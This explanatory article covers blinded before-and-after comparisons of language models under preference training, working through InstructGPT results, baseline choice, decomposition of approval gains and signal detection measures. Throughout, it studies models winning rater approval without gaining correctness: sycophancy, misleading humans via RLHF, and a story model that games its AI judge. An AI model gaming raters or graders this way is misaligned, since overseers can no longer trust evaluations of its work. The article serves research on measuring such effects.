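# Blinded comparisons of language models before and after preference training

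## What the comparison is and what it is meant to show

A blinded before-and-after comparison tests how preference training changes a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Preference training tunes the model towards answers that people approve of. Researchers have the versions from before and after this training answer the same questions, and human raters judge the answers without knowing which version wrote which. Approval is expected to rise, so the researchers also measure, independently of the raters, how many answers are correct. If raters approve more answers but the number of correct answers does not rise, the model may have learned to win approval from people who cannot check the answers properly. This inference needs more assumptions than it first appears to.

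### How preference training works

Developers start with a pretrained model, which they have trained on a huge body of mostly web text. It is good at continuing text, which is different from answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from one such model, Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush, then went on to Jeb Bush, John McCain, internet gambling law and fragments of calendar data.

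Supervised fine-tuning deals with most of that. People write example answers, and developers train the model to imitate them, producing the SFT model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, which turned OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The supervised fine-tuning step used about 13,000 prompts.

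Human contractors then judge the answers. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, they ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Much of the method's appeal is that judging answers is easier than writing them. But a ranking only shows which answers were preferred to the others. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, and every answer in the ranking may have been wrong.

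Reinforcement learning, the step that follows, needs a score for each answer the model tries out, and paying people for all those scores would cost too much. That is the reason *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, gives for putting a second model in the raters' place. This reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Developers fit it by minimizing, over all the pairs,

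−log σ( r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores thus becomes a forecast of which answer a rater would pick. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, except so far as the raters' choices already reflected it.

In the last step, the SFT model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains directly on the preferred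 and rejected answers. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that DPO is more stable but that PPO can outperform it when carefully tuned.

After pretraining, developers now use preference training and also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The differences between a finished model and its pretrained version therefore reflect a good deal more than the influence of raters.

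### One trial, from the rater's side

Some comparisons show the rater a single answer and ask whether it is correct. In the reading task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the rater opened a web page with a long article, a question about it, two possible answers, and a model's choice between them, with its argument. One question asked what the writer of a political article saw as the drawback of the role emotion now plays in politics. The model's text opened with "I think Answer A is right" and cited a party leader who had wept during a conference speech.

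The rater had three minutes to choose one of five responses, ranging from certainty that A was right, through "I'm not sure", to certainty that B was right. There was also a box for the reason. The researchers counted an answer as approved only if the rater's confidence in it was above 50%, so an undecided rater did not count as approving. For a second task, on computer programs, raters had ten minutes and could write test cases and run the code. Nobody judged the same question twice, because a second look might have improved the judgment.

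The approval rate is the share of answers that raters accept in this way. To interpret this rate, researchers need a gold label for each answer. A gold label is a reference verdict on whether the answer is correct, obtained without the raters under study. The gold labels for the reading questions came from three to five people working with no time limit, and those for the programs came from test suites averaging 34 tests per problem.

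Researchers can use gold labels to compute two further rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that raters approve, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they approve. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are correct, and raters approve 48 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The true positive rate is 80%, the false positive rate is 45%, and the approval rate is 66%. A rise in the approval rate could come from the model giving more correct answers, from raters approving a larger share of correct answers, or from raters approving a larger share of wrong ones. A short formula can separate these contributions.

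In other comparisons, raters see two answers to the same prompt side by side and judge which is better. The usual summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time. Not all interfaces allow ties. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice.

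A win rate is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. A rater who prefers one answer may think both are right or both are wrong, so we can't calculate a false positive rate from the choices alone. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this by also asking raters for a quality rating from 1 to 7 and a set of yes-or-no flags, including one for invented facts.

In either form, blinding means that raters don't know which model produced an answer, though researchers sometimes withhold more. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, three people judged each answer without knowing which training method was used or how an automated judge, GPT-5.1, had already judged the answer. These precautions are meant to keep expectations from influencing judgments, since a rater who believes the newer model is better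 will tend to give it the benefit of the doubt.

Even with these precautions, raters still see the answer itself, and preference training changes how answers look. Lambert contrasts a single sentence of sleep advice, typical of an early model, with the kind of answer modern models give, which has headings, numbered steps and bullet points. Preference training can also leave stock phrases such as "Certainly!" After a few dozen answers, an attentive rater may well be able to sort them into two kinds without seeing the models' names. Blinding also does not control for how practised or tired the rater is by the time they reach a given answer.

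### Correctness, approval and the training reward

The argument depends on distinguishing three quantities, each of which Wen and colleagues treat as a score attached to a question and an answer. True correctness is what the developers want. Establishing it usually takes several experts with unlimited time, which is too expensive for training at scale. Human approval is the verdict of individual people under time pressure, who take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and are known to pass flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The training reward is the automatic estimate of human approval that training optimizes. It reproduces the raters' weaknesses and adds some errors of its own.

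Wen and colleagues' programming task shows how far apart the training reward, raters' verdicts and true correctness can be. The task used no learned reward model. A pilot study had found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the suite. Raters' verdicts correlated at 0.59 with this crude reward and at only 0.49 with true correctness.

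Why should pushing up the training reward raise approval and leave correctness where it was? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work through the mathematics for an idealized version of the training. If p(y | x) is the probability that the before model gives answer y to prompt x, the fully optimized after model gives it with probability

p′(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

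where β sets how hard the training pushes and Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. In this picture training invents no new answers. It reweights the ones the before model could already give, in favour of those with high reward. Any feature of answers then becomes more common on a given prompt exactly when answers that have it carry a larger average weight, exp(β r), than answers that lack it.

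Shapira and colleagues focus on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model can learn this preference, and optimization then amplifies it. But the result holds for any feature, including correctness. On a given prompt, correct answers become more frequent only if the reward model scores them above wrong ones on this weighted average.

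Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and a fifth of its answers, right and wrong alike, include a supporting quotation from the passage. The reward model's scores don't depend on correctness, but they are high enough for quotations to give those answers four times the weight of the others. After training, half of all answers contain a quotation, and half are still correct. If raters approve 70% of answers with a quotation and 40% of those without, approval rises from 46% to 55%. Wen and colleagues reported a broadly similar rise in approval among real raters. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute the training set-up behind that result in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, partly because the reward models for the reading task never received the story that the questions were about.

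The example works only because the raters share the reward model's bias toward quotations, but raters need not share it. Optimization can also raise the reward through quirks that would fool no one. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare word fragments because these happen to raise the score. People would immediately reject such answers, so approval would fall. The comparison needs human raters because a high training reward alone is not evidence that anyone has been fooled.

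### From a rise in approval to exploitation

Researchers want to test whether preference training exploited the raters, meaning that approval rose because the model learned features that win approval whether or not an answer is correct. They observe only that approval rose. Five premises connect this observation to the conclusion that the training exploited the raters. If one of them fails, something else could have produced the rise, though the training may still have exploited the raters.

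The comparison is like a teacher marking two piles of a pupil's history essays, one from before a course in exam technique and one from after it, with names and dates removed. The later essays get better marks. Did the course teach the pupil to write to please the marker?

1. The two models differ only in the preference training. This is harder to arrange than it sounds. The standard InstructGPT models, for example, also received further training on ordinary pretraining text during the PPO step, which Ouyang and colleagues added to repair losses on other tasks. In the parallel, the pupil changed schools in the same term, and the new school has a better history teacher.

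2. Raters did not know which model they were judging. Suppose the course teaches everyone to open with the same rhetorical question. The teacher, who recommended the course, recognizes the opening and marks generously.

3. Correctness did not rise enough to explain the gain. The premise allows for some improvement, so long as it is too small to account for the extra approval. It fails if the pupil spent the course learning history. The later essays have fewer wrong dates and better evidence, and they deserve their marks.

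4. Raters applied the same standards to both models. A rater can break this premise without any idea of who wrote what, since people's preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row. The teacher marked the early essays on Monday morning with a reference book open, and the later ones on Friday night with the book shut.

5. The extra approval of wrong answers came from optimizing for approval, not from subtler mistakes or incidental style. Perhaps the pupil now knows the period so well that the only errors left are obscure ones, which a busy teacher will miss. Or the school has handed out laptops, and typed pages look more careful than handwritten ones. Either way the teacher lets more mistakes through, though nothing in the course taught the pupil to get mistakes past a marker.

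## Choosing the "before" model

The first premise, that the two models differ only in preference training, depends on which model researchers choose as the reference. In Ouyang and colleagues' comparisons, the largest InstructGPT model won 85% of the time against one reference and 71% against another, although the raters came from the same team. The choice can also determine whether a model appears to have become more or less truthful.

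### InstructGPT against three references

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, using a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates recognized sensitive content and how often they agreed with the researchers. For each prompt, a contractor rated every answer from 1 to 7 and then ranked them all, with ties encouraged. The prompts came from customers whose data had not been used in training. The researchers chose the SFT model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) as the common baseline because its performance was near the middle of the group. They counted how often contractors preferred the answers from each of the other models to the baseline's. To save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons.

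The 85% win rate, give or take three points, is against raw GPT-3. This is the broadest comparison available because it includes the effects of everything done after pretraining: the example answers, the rankings, PPO and the additional pretraining text. It also reflects GPT-3's tendency to continue a text instead of answering. In one example the researchers selected, the prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 added three more writing assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. A rater could reasonably prefer the story, but that preference is not evidence of which model is more often correct.

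Prompting removes much of that difference. Ouyang and colleagues put a prefix with worked examples before each request, so that the natural continuation was an answer. InstructGPT won 71% (±4 points) of comparisons against this few-shot GPT-3. This comparison measures what training added beyond what a good prompt could do, so the result depends on how good the prompt was. Two of the researchers had competed to write it, with an hour each. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's summary of the work, suggests that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were difficult to bring out by prompting. The training used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining, according to the summary. If the suggestion is right, more work on the prompt might have narrowed the gap further.

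The SFT model is the usual "before" model for isolating the effect of preference training, because both models have learned from example answers. InstructGPT beat it 73.4% of the time (±2 points).

These percentages can't simply be subtracted from one another. The logistic formula used for reward models offers a rough way round this. It gives each model a single score, and a win rate w then corresponds to a gap between two scores of

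ln( w / (1 − w) )

A win rate of 85% corresponds to a gap of 1.73, 71% to 0.90, and 73.4% to 1.02. On this scale, a prompt alone closes about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and training on example answers closes about two fifths. After that training, roughly three fifths of the gap is left for preference training and anything else that changed during the PPO step. The calculation is crude. It places few-shot GPT-3 slightly above the SFT model, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' overall results ranked them in the opposite order, and the error margins of the 71% and 73.4% win rates overlap.

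Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the gain depended on who had supplied the training data. They hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices had been in the training data.

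So the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But held-out labelers can't rule out that it learned to exploit weaknesses most people share. If almost everyone finds a confidently stated falsehood convincing, a new group of raters will reproduce the result. The researchers did change the labelers' instructions in a way that works against exploitation. They asked labelers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, though labelers could only mark down falsehoods they noticed.

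### The verdict on truthfulness depends on the reference too

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers flag invented facts in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text, where the answer should contain only information from that text. The labelers flagged 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's, which looks like clear progress.

The result reverses when the SFT model is the reference. OpenAI's web summary puts the rate of invented facts at 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the SFT model and 17.2% for InstructGPT. (The research paper pools three sizes of model, which may be why its figure for InstructGPT is a little higher.) InstructGPT therefore invented facts less than half as often as GPT-3, but more than twice as often as the SFT model.

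The table shows these rates alongside Ouyang and colleagues' results for the 175-billion-parameter models on two public tests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. DROP's questions about a passage require some counting or comparing, and answers are scored by their overlap with a reference answer.

| | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's win rate against this model | 85% | 73% | – |
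| Answers with invented facts | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA answers both true and informative | 25% | 27% | 69% |
| DROP score, no worked examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| DROP score, with worked examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 33.3 |

On TruthfulQA the choice of reference hardly matters, since InstructGPT is far ahead of both GPT-3 and the SFT model. On DROP without worked examples it matters a great deal, because almost all of the loss in correctness from GPT-3 to InstructGPT was already present in the SFT model, before any reward model was involved. Someone who compares InstructGPT only with GPT-3 sees approval rise while correctness falls sharply, and could easily blame the raters. With a few worked examples in the prompt, most of the loss disappears, so the fine-tuned models had probably stopped answering in the expected form rather than lost the ability to read.

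Raters preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model, and InstructGPT invented information more often. These results suggest exploitation but don't establish it. Labelers flagged the inventions, and a labeler who flags an invention has not been fooled by it. The two results also come largely from different prompts. Summaries and questions about a supplied text made up less than 7% of the customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues categorized, while the win rate covers all of them, including many requests for stories and ideas. These totals don't show whether raters favoured the particular answers that contained inventions.

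The SFT model's rate may also be low because the model says little, which gives it fewer chances to invent things. When the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 85% of the SFT model's TruthfulQA answers were true, but only 21% were both true and informative. The figures for InstructGPT were 61% and 32%.

Starting from the SFT model has a drawback too, since the comparison can't detect harm already done by the supervised step. In 2024 Lin, Gao and colleagues reported that the standard training recipe often makes models state more false facts, and they traced causes to both the supervised step and the reinforcement learning step. For instance, training a model on example answers that contain knowledge new to it can encourage it to make things up. Researchers need the SFT model to isolate the effect of raters' preferences and the pretrained model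 to measure the effect of the whole procedure.

### Separating the reward from the extra work

Using an SFT model as the before model still doesn't control for human labor, because more has usually gone into the after model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarize whole novels. The model summarized short passages, then summarized those summaries, and repeated this until it had one summary of the book. The researchers first trained an imitation model, the equivalent of an SFT model, and then trained it further with many rounds of RLHF based on labelers' comparisons of summaries.

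The resulting model clearly outperformed the imitation model. But it had received both the examples and the comparisons, so some of its advantage might come from more hours of human work. The fair test would be to spend the same labeling budget on writing more examples. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods separately on short sections of books and found that reinforcement learning scaled better than imitation, which makes extra labor a less likely explanation.

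Their best summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* also suggest why raters might prefer such a model. The imitation model's summary breaks off from his political career to introduce a woman named Laura who has breast cancer. The other summary moves logically from his election to his domestic and foreign policy, so a reader can prefer it without checking any facts.

Best-of-n sampling is a different kind of control, in which researchers draw n answers from the SFT model, score each with the reward model, and keep the highest-scoring one. This applies the same reward as preference training without changing the SFT model, so every answer is one the SFT model could have produced. If best-of-n raises approval as much as PPO does, with the same effect on correctness, then selecting answers by reward score is enough to explain the gain in approval.

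It takes surprisingly few draws to produce a high win rate. Suppose that raters rank answers consistently and that the reward model ranks them the same way. The best of n answers then beats one fresh answer with probability

n / (n + 1)

because each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best of them all. With three draws this comes to 75%, about the same as InstructGPT's win rate over the SFT model. Real raters are less consistent (Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time), so in practice matching that win rate would take more draws. Still, the calculation makes a win rate of 73.4% look less like the arrival of a new ability and more like a better choice among answers the SFT model already gave.

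Researchers can also match the two methods by how far each departs from the SFT model. They usually measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, on which the PPO penalty is based. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 0.43 for three draws. If PPO led to more approval of wrong answers than best-of-n at the same divergence, researchers would have reason to suspect the reinforcement learning step itself.

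Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried a version of best-of-n on story writing without a separate reward model. They had models from the open Qwen3 family write several stories for each prompt, then compare every pair and select a winner. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the selected stories beat unselected ones even when there were only two candidates. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

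### Earlier rounds and rewards for correctness

Developers often repeat preference training over several rounds, collecting new human judgments of the latest model's answers each time. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a roughly weekly cycle in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They started from a model they had trained to behave as if every conversation began with a long prompt describing a good assistant, so their original reference model was closer to a prompted pretrained model than to an SFT model.

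Meta trained five successive versions of Llama 2 (released in 2023) on preferences. It made the first four by fine-tuning the model on its own highest-scoring answers, and added PPO only in the fifth. The fourth and fifth versions therefore differ in both method and data. Meta also looked at the fifth version before PPO, which helps separate the two changes.

A comparison with the previous round's model isolates the effect of the latest batch of feedback. This helps a developer decide whether to release an update, but it can make a large cumulative change look small. If each of four updates wins 60% of comparisons with its predecessor, the logistic formula implies that the last model would beat the starting model about 84% of the time. False approval can build up in the same way, since a two-point rise in the false positive rate could easily be too small to detect in any one round and still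 add up to eight points after four.

The remaining candidate is a second trained model, so it isn't strictly a "before" model. Researchers train it from the same starting model, with the same prompts and amount of training, but reward correct answers instead of approved ones, as Wen and colleagues did for one of their controls. Reinforcement learning can change a model's style and narrow its range of answers whatever the reward is, so this control will show those changes too. If raters approve more wrong answers only from the model rewarded for approval, the reward is the likely cause. If they do so for both models, the cause is probably something else about further training. This control works only for tasks where correct answers can be identified during training, which excludes most of what people ask chatbots to do.

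### When the "before" model has already learned to please

The clean sequence from pretrained model to SFT model to RLHF is harder to find today. Most commercial developers release only the finished model, but the Allen Institute for AI also publishes the intermediate versions of its Tülu 3 and OLMo models. For Tülu 3, developers fine-tuned Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 on example answers, then applied DPO, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Anyone can study preference training by comparing the models from before and after DPO, and study the effect of rewarding correct answers by comparing the last two models.

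Even these versions don't fully isolate the effect of preference training. Other chat models wrote much of the example data for Tülu 3, and many of those models had gone through preference training. The SFT model may have picked up some of their habits by imitation, and if so, a comparison that starts from it will understate the effect of preference training. A language model also supplied most of the judgments for the DPO step, so any weaknesses the tuned model exploits are primarily those of that judge.

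Motwani and colleagues' study, which used human raters, shows both complications. Three native English speakers with professional experience of creative writing each judged 500 pairs of stories, in randomized order and without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time, and all three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. They showed no significant preference for longer stories. The trained model won more often on the overall judgment than on any of the six specific qualities they also judged, such as plot and coherence, where it won between 61.5% and 66.5% of the time.

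Motwani and colleagues call the reference the "base" model, a term that often means a raw pretrained model, but theirs was Qwen3-4B after its developers had trained it to follow instructions. The 70.5% therefore measures improvement over a finished assistant and is not directly comparable to InstructGPT's 85% over raw GPT-3.

The reward didn't come from people either. A frozen copy of the before model compared the stories against a list of criteria. The researchers introduced these one at a time because, with a fixed list, the training reward kept climbing while GPT-5.2's evaluations showed no consistent improvement over the before model's stories. The model had learned to score well with the judge without writing better. Human raters later preferred the stories from the improved method, which confirmed that its gains carried over to people. Training used no human judgments, so the model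 couldn't directly learn the weaknesses of human raters, though it could still have found ones that people and the judge share. A request for a story has no correct answer, so no gold label could separate appeal from quality.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, show how much the starting point can matter when the reward stays the same. They trained four models that their developers had already post-trained. The reward combined scores from language models with the results of small programs that checked explicit requirements such as length. On a creative writing benchmark, Qwen3-4B started at 59.4 and gained 20.4 points, while GLM-4.7-Flash started at 80.4 and gained only 2.9. There may have been little room left at the top of the scale, or GLM-4.7-Flash may have already learned what this reward favours.

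The second possibility is a serious problem for anyone looking for exploitation. If earlier training has already taught a model to win over raters, another round may add very little. The comparison will then find no rise in false approval, even if the model exploits raters.

### What else differed between the models

Even with a sensible "before" model, researchers have to check that preference training is the only difference between it and the "after" model. InstructGPT is a good case for this check because Ouyang and colleagues describe their methods in unusual detail.

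InstructGPT's PPO training started from a different model than the SFT baseline. Ouyang and colleagues trained the baseline for 16 passes through the example answers, and the starting model for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. They found that the results after PPO were not very sensitive to the choice of starting model, so it probably explains little of the 73.4%.

The pretraining text that they added during PPO is a bigger concern. It made little difference to labelers' preferences but a large difference to correctness. On SQuAD v2, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, the SFT model scored 57.7 without worked examples. PPO alone lowered the score to 43.7, and adding the pretraining text raised it to 59.9. Someone who compares the SFT model with the standard InstructGPT would see no loss of reading ability on this test, because the added text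 made up for the 14 points lost by optimizing for the reward alone.

Test prompts can also favour one model. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used prompts that customers had written for earlier InstructGPT models, and people who expect a model to follow instructions write differently from people who expect it to continue a text. The researchers acknowledged that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. They repeated the evaluation with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is good evidence that the prompts did not cause the preference for InstructGPT.

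Researchers also have to pick one version of each model from many. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model's scores to choose both the SFT baseline and the prefix for few-shot GPT-3. Both baselines were therefore slightly selected for reward, as in best-of-n sampling, which would tend to make the gain from PPO look smaller than it was. They chose the final PPO models by highest human ratings, which makes the gain look larger, because luck usually accounts for part of the top version's rating. Using new ratings for the final comparison removes this second bias.

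Choosing which answers to compare raises a similar issue. For the Obama memoir, Wu and colleagues published the highest-rated of six summaries from the reinforcement learning model and the highest-rated of nine from the imitation model. The imitation model had more chances to produce a good summary, so the published pair, if anything, understates the difference between the models.

Finally, researchers have to choose the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. For the sample answers in their paper, Ouyang and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for InstructGPT and 0.7 for GPT-3, which does badly at higher settings. They noted that this slightly disadvantaged InstructGPT. Using the same temperature for both would not necessarily have been fairer. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce the variety of a model's answers, so at equal settings the after model may behave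 like a before model with the temperature turned down. In that case, lowering the before model's temperature would gain some of the same extra approval without any training. Wu and colleagues generally chose their settings using human evaluations of each task. If researchers do this separately for the before and after models, they compare each model at its best temperature.

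## Splitting an approval gain into its parts

A model's approval rate combines raters' verdicts on its correct answers with their verdicts on its wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, S the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. Raters approve a share S of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is

A = pS + (1 − p)F

Preference training can change p, S and F all at once. To find out how much each change contributed, write Δ for the after value minus the before value, and put a bar over a letter for the average of the two values. Then

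ΔA = Δp(S̄ − F̄) + p̄ΔS + (1 − p̄)ΔF

The first term is the gain from giving more correct answers. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one raises the chance of approval from F to S, a gain of S − F. The second term is the gain from raters approving correct answers more often, and the third is the gain from their approving wrong answers more often. The three terms add up exactly to the change in approval.

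Here is an invented but realistic case:

| | Before | After | Average | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct (p) | 50% | 55% | 52.5% | +5 |
| True positive rate (S) | 70% | 80% | 75% | +10 |
| False positive rate (F) | 40% | 55% | 47.5% | +15 |
| Approval rate (A) | 55% | 68.75% | | +13.75 |

The three parts of the gain are

- more correct answers: 0.05 × (0.75 − 0.475) = 1.4 points
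- correct answers approved more often: 0.525 × 0.10 = 5.3 points
- wrong answers approved more often: 0.475 × 0.15 = 7.1 points

Additional correct answers explain only a tenth of the rise in approval, although a developer could truthfully announce that both correctness and approval had risen. The extra correct answers contribute little because raters were already approving almost half of the wrong ones. Slightly more than half of the gain comes from raters approving wrong answers that they would previously have rejected.

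### Where the method comes from, and why its weights are a choice

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published this kind of split in 1955. One town can have a higher death rate than another because its residents are older, or because people of the same age die more often there. Kitagawa wanted to measure how much each contributed. In the approval formula, correct and wrong answers take the place of age groups, and approvals take the place of deaths.

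The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version based on regression in 1973, without knowing of Kitagawa's work or each other's. Oaxaca used his to estimate wage discrimination against women. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) shows that the two methods give identical results when the outcome is yes or no, the explanatory variables only sort cases into categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. Approval and correctness meet the first two conditions. Kitagawa's version needs only proportions, so anyone can apply it to a published study without the raw data.

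The formula uses averages by convention, and other weights can give very different results. Suppose a model's share of correct answers rises from 30% to 70% after preference training. Raters approve 90% of correct answers both before and after, but their approval of wrong answers rises from 10% to 80%. Overall approval rises by 53 points. Using the approval rates from before training, a correct answer is 80 points more likely to be approved than a wrong one, so the extra correct answers account for 32 of the 53 points. Using the rates from after training, the difference is only 10 points, and the extra correct answers account for 4.

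Both figures are valid. Approval would have risen by 32 points if only correctness had changed. It would fall by 4 points if the after model returned to its old level of correctness while raters stayed as easy to please as they had become. The formula with averages gives 18. One argument for averaging is that swapping the two models then changes only the signs of the parts. *A new method to attribute differences in total deaths between groups* applies this test of robustness to two other methods, and both fail it. Kitagawa also described a version that keeps the overlap as a separate term. The choice among these methods matters little in the first example, because the correctness part lies between 1.25 and 1.5 points whichever weights researchers use.

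In the formula, F is the false positive rate across all of a model's wrong answers. Wen and colleagues, whose raters' false positive rates rose by 18 to 24 points, calculated those rates only on questions that both models had answered wrongly. This makes the comparison fairer, since both models face the same questions, but it means that putting the published rates into the formula won't exactly reproduce the published gain in approval.

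The split is arithmetic and can't identify a cause, whatever the weights, as *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* notes of its own use of Kitagawa's method. Economists have the same difficulty with pay gaps, where the part that education and experience don't explain may reflect discrimination or something unmeasured, such as school quality. In the approval formula, F could rise because the remaining errors are harder to spot.

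### Leniency and loss of discrimination

Raters may approve more wrong answers because they have become worse at telling right from wrong, or because they have become more willing to approve any answer. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. In *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) illustrate the problem with hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also produces more false memories. Hypnosis might improve memory, or only make people more willing to report memories they are unsure of.

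The theory assumes that each answer makes some impression of correctness on the rater, who approves if the impression is strong enough. The cut-off is called the criterion. Correct answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. If impressions follow a bell curve in each group, with the same spread, S and F determine two numbers:

d′ = z(S) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(S) + z(F) ]

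The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The distance between raters' average impressions of correct and wrong answers is d′, which is 0 if raters can't tell the two apart. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between those averages is c, and a negative c means raters are biased towards approval.

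In the worked example, z(S) and z(F) are 0.524 and −0.253 for the before model, and 0.842 and 0.126 for the after model. So d′ falls only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.72, while c moves from −0.14 to −0.48. Raters remained almost as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but mainly became more lenient. If only c had changed, F would have risen from 40% to about 54%, so leniency accounts for nearly 14 of the 15 points.

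If S had instead stayed at 70% while F rose by the same amount, to 55%, d′ would have fallen by half, to 0.40. Raters would have lost much of their ability to discriminate.

Simpler measures can miss a change in leniency. In the example, raters correctly judge 65.0% of the before model's answers and 64.3% of the after model's. Their accuracy barely changes because the extra correct answers they approve nearly offset the extra wrong ones. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this criticism of research on people working with AI systems. Such research often measures how accurate people are and how often they agree with the system, so it overlooks shifts in how much evidence they require.

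If the judgments are independent, the difference in d′ has a standard error of about 0.26 with 200 answers from each model, so a fall of 0.06 is very weak evidence of a change on its own. The standard error for c is about 0.13, so a shift of 0.35 is much stronger evidence.

The theory also separates d′ from the criterion, c, only approximately. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written after a prompt stated what share of them were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should have changed only c. It moved c by 1.19 on average, but d′ also changed by 0.14, in no consistent direction. The size of the effect may be different for human judges, but it is a reason not to read much into small changes in d′.

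Yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether the two bell curves have the same spread. If the spreads differ, a change in leniency alone can alter d′. Stanislaw and Todorov recommend checking the spreads with graded ratings. A five-level confidence scale, like the one Wen and colleagues used, gives four possible cut-offs, each with its own S and F, so researchers can test whether the four pairs fit the equal-spread model. The criterion also depends partly on where researchers place the cut-off. Wen and colleagues counted "unsure" as not approving. Had they counted it as approving, S and F would have been the same or higher, and c the same or lower.

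### Whether leniency counts as exploitation

A change in leniency can come from either the raters or the answers, because the formulas depend only on where the criterion lies relative to the impressions. S and F are the same whether raters lower the criterion by a third of a standard deviation or every answer from the after model makes an impression that much stronger. When raters see both models' answers mixed together and can't tell them apart, stronger impressions are the more plausible explanation, because raters can't apply a different standard to each model. If they judge the models in separate sessions, their standards may have changed.

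If the answers themselves cause the stronger impressions, leniency nearly meets the definition of exploitation, because some feature, such as a supporting quotation, is winning approval for correct and wrong answers alike. A fall in d′ is weaker evidence of exploitation in one respect, because subtler errors would lower it even without such a feature.

One objection is that leniency can be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who decide whether to accept advice from an AI system. Accepting more of it makes them more accurate when the system is more accurate than they are, and can make them less accurate when it isn't. Raters, too, have reason to be more lenient towards a model that is right more often. To give as many right verdicts as possible, a rater should set the criterion at

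c = ln( (1 − p) / p ) / d′

For the before model in the example, which is right half the time, this is 0. For the after model, it is −0.28. Five extra points of correctness would therefore justify most of the observed shift of 0.35 if the rater knew which model had written each answer, but blinded raters don't. They may still treat polish as a sign of competence. This is often reasonable with human writers, but it doesn't work if training has added the same polish to every answer.

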